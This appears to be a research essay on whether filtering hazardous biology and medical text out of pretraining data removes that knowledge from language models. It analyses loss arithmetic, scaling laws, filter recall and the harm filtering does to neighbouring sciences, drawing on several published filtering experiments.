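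Larger models trained on more text vary less between seeds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* with three seeds. They report standard deviations of 0.0004 to 0.0014 nats for models with 360 million parameters, and 0.0001 to 0.0005 nats for models with 1.3 billion. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but both ranges are clearly lower than the result for the 50-million-parameter model.

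Training on very little text has the opposite effect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. Changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the text produced nearly as much variation as changing both. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had standard deviations from 0.0002 to 0.0032, but each run also used a different sample of text, so the seeds caused only part of this variation.

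A fall of 0.0094 nats would usually be distinguishable from this variation. A fall of 0.001 would be too small to distinguish from the variation between the smallest models, but might be detectable at 1.3 billion parameters. A fall of 0.0001 is no larger than the lowest standard deviation in any of these studies.

Repeating the runs helps, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups of runs, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

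n = 16 × σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a difference of 0.001 between models like those of Ajroldi and colleagues, that means nearly 120 models trained with the hazardous text and as many without it. For a difference of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, it means 400 in each group.

Engineering choices change average loss more than seeds do. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues lowered average loss by about 0.013 nats by switching to a better way of updating the parameters, which is more than the 0.0094 in the table. They also found that two published methods had looked good partly because the model used for comparison stored its parameters in 16 bits. Storing them in 32 bits lowered that model's loss by 0.08 to 0.15 nats. So a change in rounding can move the average by about as much as a one-nat improvement on everything the biology blocklist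 flagged, or more.

### Compared with extra compute

Developers know fairly well how much loss they can buy with a larger training run, because they fit scaling laws to the results of smaller ones. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated the lowest loss a developer can reach with C arithmetic operations as

L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084)

The 1.030 is a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove because text is never fully predictable.

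Take C = 3 × 10²¹, roughly what it costs to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The second term is then 0.956, and the loss is 1.986 nats. To lower the loss by 0.001, the second term has to fall to 0.955, which requires multiplying the compute by

(0.956 / 0.955)^(1/0.084) ≈ 1.012

or adding about 1.2%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Fall in average loss | Compute needed for the same fall |
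|---|---|
| 0.084 | three times as much |
| 0.0094 | 12% more |
| 0.001 | 1.2% more |
| 0.0001 | 0.12% more |

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answer. If the loss is 2 nats and falls as compute to the power −0.05, with no floor, then 1% more compute multiplies the loss by 1.01^(−0.05), or 0.9995, and lowers it by 0.001 nats. An exponent of 0.05 is realistic for a law of this kind, since *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) obtained 0.048 and 0.052 from published plots.

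The two exponents, 0.05 and 0.084, are closer than they look because the larger one applies only to the loss above the floor. That part is a little under half of the total here, so the larger exponent acts like one of 0.04 on the whole loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar effect in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, where leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

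Hu and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on any fitted law. Doubling a 360-million-parameter model's training from 14 billion to 29 billion tokens lowered its loss by 0.062 nats. Between 55 billion and 115 billion tokens, each doubling lowered it by only 0.035 nats. At these rates, lowering the loss by 0.001 nats takes 1.1% more training in the earlier range and 2.0% more in the later one.

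The same small fall in loss therefore takes more compute as a model gets better. Under Ajroldi and colleagues' scaling law, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would need about 2.5% more compute to lower its loss by 0.001 nats. But 10²⁵ operations is thousands of times more compute than their runs used, and they say it is unclear whether their results hold at much larger scales.

The law isn't accurate enough for a developer to detect a missing subject from a higher-than-predicted loss. Its typical error was 0.0056 nats on the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Ajroldi and colleagues had kept out of the fit. That is several times the 0.001 nats by which average loss rises when loss on 0.1% of the text rises by 1 nat.

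### A tiny change can contain a lot of learning

A small drop in average loss can reflect a lot of learning in total, because the average is taken over every token in the corpus. The total improvement is f × N × d, where N is the number of tokens in the corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.01% is 1.5 billion tokens, so an improvement of 1 nat on each adds up to 1.5 billion nats, or about 2.2 billion bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats per token.

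These bits correspond to file size in data compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text, and better predictions make the file smaller. With the improved model, the compressed hazardous text would take up about 270 megabytes less.

The 270-megabyte total measures how much better the model predicts the text. The model could have learned far less than 270 megabytes of distinct information to do this, because learning a fact once saves bits on every document that repeats it. Much of the saving would also come from learning a field's vocabulary, abbreviations and paper layouts rather than hazardous facts.

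The loss can also understate how much hazardous knowledge a model has learned. Suppose the probability a model gives to the token that completes an important fact rises from 0.1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 6.8 nats. If one in 1,000 tokens of hazardous text improves this much, the loss on hazardous text falls by 0.0068 nats. If hazardous text makes up f = 0.01% of the total, the overall average falls by only 0.0000007 nats. A model could therefore learn many of the facts an expert would worry about with hardly any change in its loss, even on hazardous text.

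### A theory in which rare skills hardly register

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that applies the same arithmetic to single skills. It assumes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum might be one fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. Learning it lowers the loss from b to a, but only on the tokens where it helps. If those tokens make up a fraction p of the text, the average loss falls by p × (b − a). For a given drop in loss on those tokens, a skill's effect on the average is proportional to how often it helps in the text.

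The theory also says that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a model has learned n quanta, the remaining ones still add to its loss:

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The average then falls along a smooth power law, like the ones researchers observe, although the model acquires each skill all at once.

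The team built an artificial task to demonstrate this. It has 500 subtasks, and in each the network must determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks differ only in which bits matter and how often they come up. The team set the frequencies so that the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. A network that guesses has a loss of 0.69 nats on a subtask, and one that has solved it has a loss near zero. Solving the most common subtask therefore lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats, while solving the rarest lowers it by 0.00004, about 6,000 times less. The networks solved the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

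Whether a model learns a rare skill and how much that skill lowers average loss depend on somewhat different things. In one version of the theory, a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, so learning depends on the count, p × N, rather than the fraction p. A skill that helps with one token in a billion comes up 15,000 times in 15 trillion tokens. If that is enough to learn it, and it lowers the loss by 3 nats each time, the average falls by 0.000000003 nats. With larger corpora, models could learn even rarer skills that lower the average even less.

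*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same threshold but counts only tokens in the unique text, on the grounds that repeated passes over a corpus don't create new rare skills. By that reasoning, a subject whose pages appear six times each, as security pages did in Primus, offers less to learn than its share of the text suggests.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker than the evidence from the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. Many groups looked coherent. Group sizes fell with rank with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicted, but the team put the measurement's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The prediction is also uncertain,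 because it comes from a fit without a floor, a practice that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* criticises.

On most tokens, the loss also fell at several model sizes rather than just one. The theory can explain this if several quanta help predict the same token. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

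The point about rare skills holds despite some of these doubts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns its skills one after another at a steady pace, however rare they are. The two models differ on when a network learns a rare skill, but in both, learning it barely changes the average loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which researchers split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured.

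Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often the skill would help with prediction in the training corpus. The flagged shares in the counting studies don't measure this. Predicting nearly any sentence in a virology paper requires grammar, statistics and general biology, all of which a model can learn from other text. The skills specific to virology help predict only some of the paper's tokens, so they account for only part of d.

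### The average may still predict what it barely contains

If most of the skills behind a virology paper are general ones, a model's loss on such papers should fall whenever its average loss does. Average loss can predict the loss on hazardous text even if that text contributes little to the average, just as body weight helps predict the weight of a hand, which is less than 1% of the total. This is the main objection to drawing comfort or alarm from f × d, which only limits the size of that contribution.

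Suppose a larger model's loss is 0.1 nats lower on all text, including hazardous text. Its average loss is then 0.1 nats lower whether hazardous text makes up 10% of the corpus or 0.01%. At 0.01%, hazardous text accounts for only 0.00001 nats of that drop, but someone who knew how average loss and loss on hazardous text move together could still infer one from the other.

There is good evidence that losses on different texts do move together. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on its training data predicts its loss on other text through a simple formula:

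loss on other text ≈ K × (training loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the loss floors for the two kinds of text, and researchers fit K and κ to several models' results. The relationship also held when the datasets were very different, including some that were entirely code and others that contained no code.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved models to test what changes this curve. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, barely changed it. They concluded that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform similarly on other tasks. If that extends to hazardous subjects, a developer could fit the curve on small models and then predict a large model's loss on virology papers from its average loss, without using the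 subject's share of the corpus.

I find this objection convincing for large changes in loss on a fixed corpus, but much weaker for the small changes in the tables above. Results from Hu and colleagues illustrate both points. They trained models on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and tested them on other text. C4 excludes every page with a curly bracket, so the models had seen relatively little code or mathematical typesetting. The table gives results, in nats, for their main 360-million-parameter model.

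| Test text | Fall after nearly four times the training | Gap between best and worst of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| Other web pages (DCLM) | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Code | 0.155 | 0.078 |
| Mathematics | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Nearly four times as much training lowered the loss on every kind of text by broadly similar amounts. The final losses of the models trained from the three seeds differed by at most 0.002 nats on C4, but by up to 0.1 nats on kinds of text that were rare in their training data. Models with nearly the same average loss therefore differed on the rarer text by about as much as quadrupling the training would have changed the loss.

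Small differences between training methods were just as uninformative. Methods that did slightly better on C4 usually did slightly better on other web pages too. But methods with a lower average loss tended to do worse on mathematics, though with so few seeds this could be chance. An average loss 0.1 nats lower is therefore fair evidence of a lower loss on a rare subject, but a difference of 0.001 nats is almost no evidence.

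Accurately predicting a model's loss also doesn't establish what the model can do. In one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' examples, Mamba's loss on difficult science questions followed the curve closely, but the model never answered them better than chance. Their tests covered broad web corpora and standard benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge, so they don't show how closely loss in a narrow specialist field would follow such a curve.

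The most important limit is that the curve depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially, and that deduplicating one corpus shifted it slightly. Removing a subject also changes the data, so a curve fitted to models trained on unfiltered text may not apply to models trained on filtered text.

### What would settle it

A smooth curve of loss on proxy text against average loss, across many models trained on one corpus, would show that the average is a useful predictor for that corpus. It wouldn't show whether the two losses fall together because the models gain general skills or because larger models also learn more from the hazardous text itself.

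To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that have the same average loss but were trained on different amounts of text about the subject. If loss on proxy text were also the same, the models must have learned what they needed from other text, and average loss would remain a good guide even after filtering. If loss on proxy text were higher in models trained on less text about the subject, average loss would not reflect the effect of filtering.

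Rathi and Radford's medical experiments point to the second outcome, since their filtering raised loss on medical text, relative to other text, by as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would have. If medical loss followed the simple rule with an exponent of 0.05, that cut would raise it from 2 nats to about 3.1, so an improvement of 1 nat is a plausible size for d. But medicine is far more common than any weapons subject, and models may have less skill to lose on a rare subject.

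It would also help to split the proxy text into ordinary words and tokens that complete a specialist fact. The ordinary words in a virology paper should become easier to predict whenever a model improves in general. If the fact-completing tokens follow the same curve, even in models that never saw the specialist text, the objection is very strong. If only the ordinary words follow it, the average loss predicts how fluently a model handles the subject but not how much specialist knowledge it contains.

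The measurements wouldn't need much text. Ajroldi and colleagues' test set had 204,800 passages of about 4,100 tokens each, which gave a sampling error of about 0.0006 nats. If specialist text varies as much from passage to passage, 1,000 passages would measure the loss on a subject with a standard error of about 0.009 nats, far smaller than an effect of 1 nat. Variation between random seeds would be a bigger source of error, so researchers would have to train several models on each version of the corpus.

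## Training experiments that remove the flagged text

The most direct way to find out what flagged text contributes is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without it. If the text helps only on its own subject, the model trained without it should do worse on that subject and about as well on everything else. Several teams have made this comparison, with models of 61 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

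### Biology, at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. For the models trained on filtered text, they reached that total by using some of the remaining documents twice. Each run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and building and applying the filters added less than 1% to the computation.

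The team measured proxy knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, after leaving out 405 that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The fill-in version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options together. The model's choice is the answer to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

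| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
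| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

The classifier's threshold was 0.0105 throughout. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The general average combines MMLU, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage.

Applying the blocklist in both stages lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 points on fill-in. These drops erased 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing on multiple choice and all of it on fill-in.

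Most of the differences among the four filtered models are too small to interpret. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the fill-in scores have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The table also has only one model per combination, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between runs on the same text. The drop from the unfiltered model, however, is much larger than the sampling error in every row.

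All four filtered models trained on filtered data in both stages, so the table can't show whether the unfiltered model learned more of its proxy knowledge from the 500 billion tokens of web text or the 50 billion science-heavy tokens.

### The missing result for the 0.94% filter

The model trained with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the setting that produced the 0.94% figure, would be the most informative about prevalence. If it scored as low as the others, the smaller flagged share would contain most of the text that matters for these questions. If it scored close to the unfiltered model, much of that text would have to be in documents that only the filters that removed more text caught.

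O'Brien and colleagues trained and released this model, but their list of models marks its results as "Not Included". Researchers could get the missing number by evaluating the public model, without another training run.

The nearest published evidence is the row where the classifier was used in both stages. At a threshold of 0.0105, the filter probably removed between 2% and 5% of pretraining documents, while the blocklist removed 8.42%. The two biology scores averaged 30.5%, almost the same as the 29.9% with the blocklist in both stages. Most of the additional documents that the blocklist removed therefore seem to have taught the model little that the questions test. This fits the evidence that about nine in ten of the blocklist's flags on web text were false alarms.

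The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 0.94% filter. The documents with uncertain classifier scores, between 0.0105 and 0.5, could include plenty of proxy knowledge in unusual forms, such as lecture transcripts.

### What the biology scores measure

The filtered models still scored about ten points above chance on multiple-choice questions, but at or near chance on fill-in questions. Showing the options together evidently helps a model that lacks the specific fact, perhaps because it can pick the answer that sounds like real biology or rule out one that contradicts a textbook.

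Results on the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues set aside as too easy to guess support the same conclusion. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right, and the model trained with the blocklist throughout got 49%. Because the blocklist removed biology text, the 24-point gap suggests that guessing from the options takes some knowledge of biology.

A model might also score low because it had seen too few biology exam questions and was bad at the format. To test this, the team gave two finished models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to the documents. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and a filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

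Another experiment gives a reason for caution about small changes in score. The team had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology and mixed the results into the annealing text, hoping to lower the scores further. In most tests, the scores tended to rise instead. Since false papers shouldn't teach correct facts, the team suspected that biological-sounding text had made the models better at guessing.

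The experiment covers one model size and a modest amount of training. The team stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. These results don't rule out that a stronger model could work out more of the missing facts from general biology.

### How little the general scores moved

The general average fell by half a point when the blocklist was used throughout and rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points with the other combinations. Most of the rises are due to LAMBADA, a noisy test here. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on it in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averaged 59.0% and the filtered models averaged 58.3% to 59.2%.

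The MMLU results are slightly less favourable. Scores fell by 1.7 or 1.8 points when the blocklist alone filtered the annealing text, and by 0.1 or 1.0 points when the classifier cleared some of the flags. MMLU has more than 13,000 questions, so sampling error alone would not usually produce a fall of 1.7 points, though two training runs might differ by that much anyway.

A real loss would make sense because the blocklist discarded more of the science in the annealing mix than the classifier did. For the model in the third row, the team also replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar.

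These averages would hide most damage to a model's knowledge of biology, just as average loss hides a rare subject. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close in topic to the filtered text. If accuracy dropped by ten points in all four, and every subject counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by 0.7 points and the general average by less than 0.2.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues also trained pairs of models from scratch, with their filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text applied to one of each pair. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

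(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The 33% and the 42% don't show which filter works better. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, against 28 points for the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues on the full biology set, and a percentage of such a small lead is sensitive to small errors in both scores. The two studies also used different questions and different models, and Anthropic describes the size of its models only as medium.

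Two-thirds of the lead remained after filtering. Some of it presumably came from text the filter had missed, and some from general chemistry and biology or from clues in the answer options. The post doesn't separate these sources or report fill-in scores, which would help to do so.

The second stage that failed to help was the classifier with the best test score. With it, accuracy on the hazardous questions was slightly higher than with no filtering, though an increase that small may be chance. But if this stage worked by clearing documents that the first had flagged, it must have put back much of the text that mattered. Adding the list of names, which could only flag more text, brought no consistent improvement either.

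Performance on prose, code, general knowledge and school-level science did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. Results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. When the team filtered too aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most.

That makes Anthropic one of the few developers with a published before-and-after comparison. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in the blog post about their own work that no model provider that mentioned safety filtering had given a precise measure of its effect on capabilities.

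### Medicine, with documents or single tokens removed

When the subject is harmless, researchers can remove varying amounts of text and describe exactly what they removed. Rathi and Radford did this with medical text, training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The experiments compared document filtering, which drops every document the classifier flags, with token filtering, which keeps the document but stops the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens. If the classifier flags only a drug's name in a sentence about a hospital's budget, the model would learn to predict the rest of the sentence under token filtering. In one version of token filtering, the model can still read the flagged tokens as context, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

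The experiments removed from 3% to 50% of tokens and used 521-million-parameter models. Biology loss served as the first sign of damage to knowledge that was meant to be kept, since biology is the closest such subject to medicine. At any given medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering, so removing single tokens harmed biology less for the same damage to medicine.

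To express the effect on medicine, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. If the filtered model used C operations and an unfiltered one would need only C′, then

slowdown = C / C′

For the largest model tested, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering. The second figure is best read as an order of magnitude. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest unfiltered model used about 870 times the compute of the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore requires extending the fitted line well below the smallest model, unless the fit also used losses from partway through training. A slowdown of 30 is well within the tested range.

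Both slowdowns grew with model size. Suppose that medical loss falls as C^(−a) without filtering and as C^(−b) with it, where b is smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b were half of a, training with 100 times the compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model would still get better at medicine as it grew, but it would fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

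The loss figures are somewhat biased towards token filtering, because the method directly interferes with learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable drop on the biology, other science and humanities parts of MMLU.

A language model also graded free-text answers to common health questions. With token filtering, the answers were about a quarter as likely to be relevant and coherent, and a tenth as likely to be correct. Document filtering had a weaker effect. Neither method made answers on general topics much worse.

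### What removing a fifth of the text did to average loss

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on the same educational web corpus and measured losses directly. Their document filter removed the pages that looked most medical, which made up 20% of all tokens. The table gives the change in loss, in nats, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. For questions, the loss is the average over the tokens of the correct answer.

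| Parameters | Other web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

Loss on the remaining web text went down slightly, as one would expect when a model spends all its training on that kind of text. On medical articles from PubMed, loss rose by 0.21 nats in the largest model. If the removed web pages became harder to predict by the same amount, the average over the whole unfiltered corpus would change by

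0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.21 ≈ +0.03 nats

This figure is probably too high, because more than half of the removed documents weren't medical. So even removing a fifth of the corpus to target one subject moved the average by a few hundredths of a nat.

The same model's loss on the answers to medical questions rose by 1.27 nats, six times the rise on medical articles. On geometric average, it gave each correct token about 28% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Any fluent model can predict most of the words in an article, but a short answer to an exam question consists mostly of the fact being tested. The difference in format may also contribute, but we would expect this result if loss on a subject's text understates how much specialist knowledge a model has lost.

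These results also suggest that d, the drop in loss on a subject from training on its text, is smaller than the 1 nat that looked plausible from token filtering. Document filtering raised PubMed loss by about 0.2 nats here, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 0.4 nats if loss starts at 2 nats and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05. If 0.94% of tokens are relevant, learning from whole documents about the subject would then lower average loss by only 0.002 to 0.004 nats.

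### Text that slips past the filter

If a filter misses some documents, a model may still have enough to learn from. Glarou and Jaggi could measure how many documents their filter missed because they had a language model label 50,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus, and set some of these aside for testing. The precision at the middle setting is calculated from the published F1 score of 0.78.

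| Setting | Medical documents removed | Removed documents that are medical |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of tokens | 51% | 94% |
| Best F1 score | 85% | about 72% |
| Top 20% of tokens | 99% | 45% |

The threshold with the best F1 score, a common default, would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. To remove 99% of them, Glarou and Jaggi had to discard more non-medical documents than medical ones.

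If flagged documents are of average length, the top and bottom rows both imply that about 9% of documents are medical. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents in the same corpus, using almost the same definition of medicine. So even for a large, well-defined subject, a reasonable classifier can flag twice the share of documents that random sampling suggests.

A cutoff that catches 85% of medical documents leaves in about 15 times as much medical text as one that catches 99%. The biggest model trained on about 21 billion tokens, and roughly 1.9 billion of them (9%) would come from medical documents. Missing 15% of those leaves about 280 million tokens, while missing 1% leaves about 19 million. Glarou and Jaggi chose the stricter cutoff partly because Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that a model's loss on a filtered subject falls quickly when even a few documents about it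 get through.

Glarou and Jaggi trained another model of the same size, hiding 20% of individual tokens instead of removing 20% of the text as whole documents. Its loss on medical answers rose by 3.04 nats, compared with 1.27 for the document-filtered model, even though the document filter had caught 99% of medical documents. The document-filtered model therefore probably learned much of its remaining medical knowledge from short passages in documents about other subjects.

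Part of that gap arises because a model that isn't trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities even when it could have worked out the answer. But token filtering also did better on Rathi and Radford's graded answers, which depend less directly on the probability of particular words. For medicine, at least, a count of documents about the subject misses other text that teaches a model about it.

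The number of missed tokens also grows with the corpus. If 1% of a corpus is relevant and the filter misses 2% of that, it leaves 100 million relevant tokens in a corpus of 500 billion tokens and 3 billion in a corpus of 15 trillion. If learning a fact depends on how often it appears, a larger training run will learn more from the text that a filter with the same recall misses. The growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found doesn't contradict this, because they measured it against an unfiltered model that also saw more text.

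One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more text. Rathi and Radford found that this can make even weak classifiers effective if the training run is large enough. Glarou and Jaggi point out that it also worsens the model's performance in all areas.

The effect of removing a small amount of text depends partly on what the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove knowledge of science and engineering because the facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents. They contrast this with general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without any precise knowledge. Earlier experiments that filtered toxic or generally harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. The hypothesis would explain why removing a small share of text works for biology but not for these general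 tendencies.

Removing a whole subject doesn't show how many times a fact must appear in the training text before a model learns it. Planting invented facts a known number of times would be a better test, because the model couldn't have learned them elsewhere. The number needed would probably depend on the model's size and on how varied the wording was, since exact copies of a page seem to teach less than new pages do.

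### Harm to nearby knowledge

The main concern about these filters is that they may also make models worse at legitimate science. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged some ordinary medical research. A model trained on less of this research might be less useful to a doctor, and general benchmarks wouldn't show the difference.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation in unrelated abilities, but this claim barely covers virology and medical genetics, the subjects most likely to suffer. They tested high-school and college biology separately from the other subjects, but left these two out of both groups because they overlap too much with WMDP. The two therefore count only towards the overall MMLU score, where they have little weight.

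The team acknowledges that removing so much text may affect models "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They argue that building more accurate filters is a tractable engineering problem, so any damage isn't an inherent limitation of filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments give a better idea of how large the damage to a neighbouring subject can be. Loss on the answers to biology questions rose by 0.30 to 0.49 nats, about a quarter to a third of the rise for medicine. Loss on general questions changed by at most 0.10 nats in either direction.

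The result is worse when measured by how well the models predict running text, because the effect of document filtering wasn't narrow at all. In the 113-million-parameter models, it raised loss on biology preprints 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as on PubMed articles. The filter had removed many nonmedical pages, and a lot of those were presumably about biology.

Rathi and Radford's finding of no noticeable drop in biology doesn't necessarily contradict this, because they measured accuracy. MMLU's two biology subjects have only 454 questions in total, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. A model can also give the right answer a lower probability and still rank it above the other three. Their sweep used biology loss to measure the damage from filtering, which would have made little sense if there were none.

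Better classifiers would help with pages that a filter removes by mistake. They would help less with documents that belong to the category but also teach ordinary science. For example, a paper on how a virus evades the immune system is proxy knowledge, but it also explains the immune system. A perfect classifier would still remove it, and the model would lose the ordinary science along with the proxy knowledge.

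Token filtering might preserve more related knowledge than document filtering, since it can hide only the specialist terms and keep the general explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering clearly outperformed document filtering at equal medical loss. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, biology loss rose by about a third as much as medical loss under both methods (0.44 against 1.27 nats for document filtering, and 1.01 against 3.04 for token filtering). Token filtering raised both losses more, however, and a document filter that did as much damage to medicine would have had to remove more text, which might have harmed biology more than token filtering did.

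A weapons filter probably does less damage, because it removes less text. Removing 0.94% leaves nearly all biology text in place, while a 20% cut aimed at medicine takes out much of what a small model could have learned about the human body. But even a narrow filter can remove knowledge from closely related fields, and virologists and vaccine researchers would be most likely to notice. Testing the public models with and without filtering on a few hundred questions from those fields would show how much the filtered models had lost.
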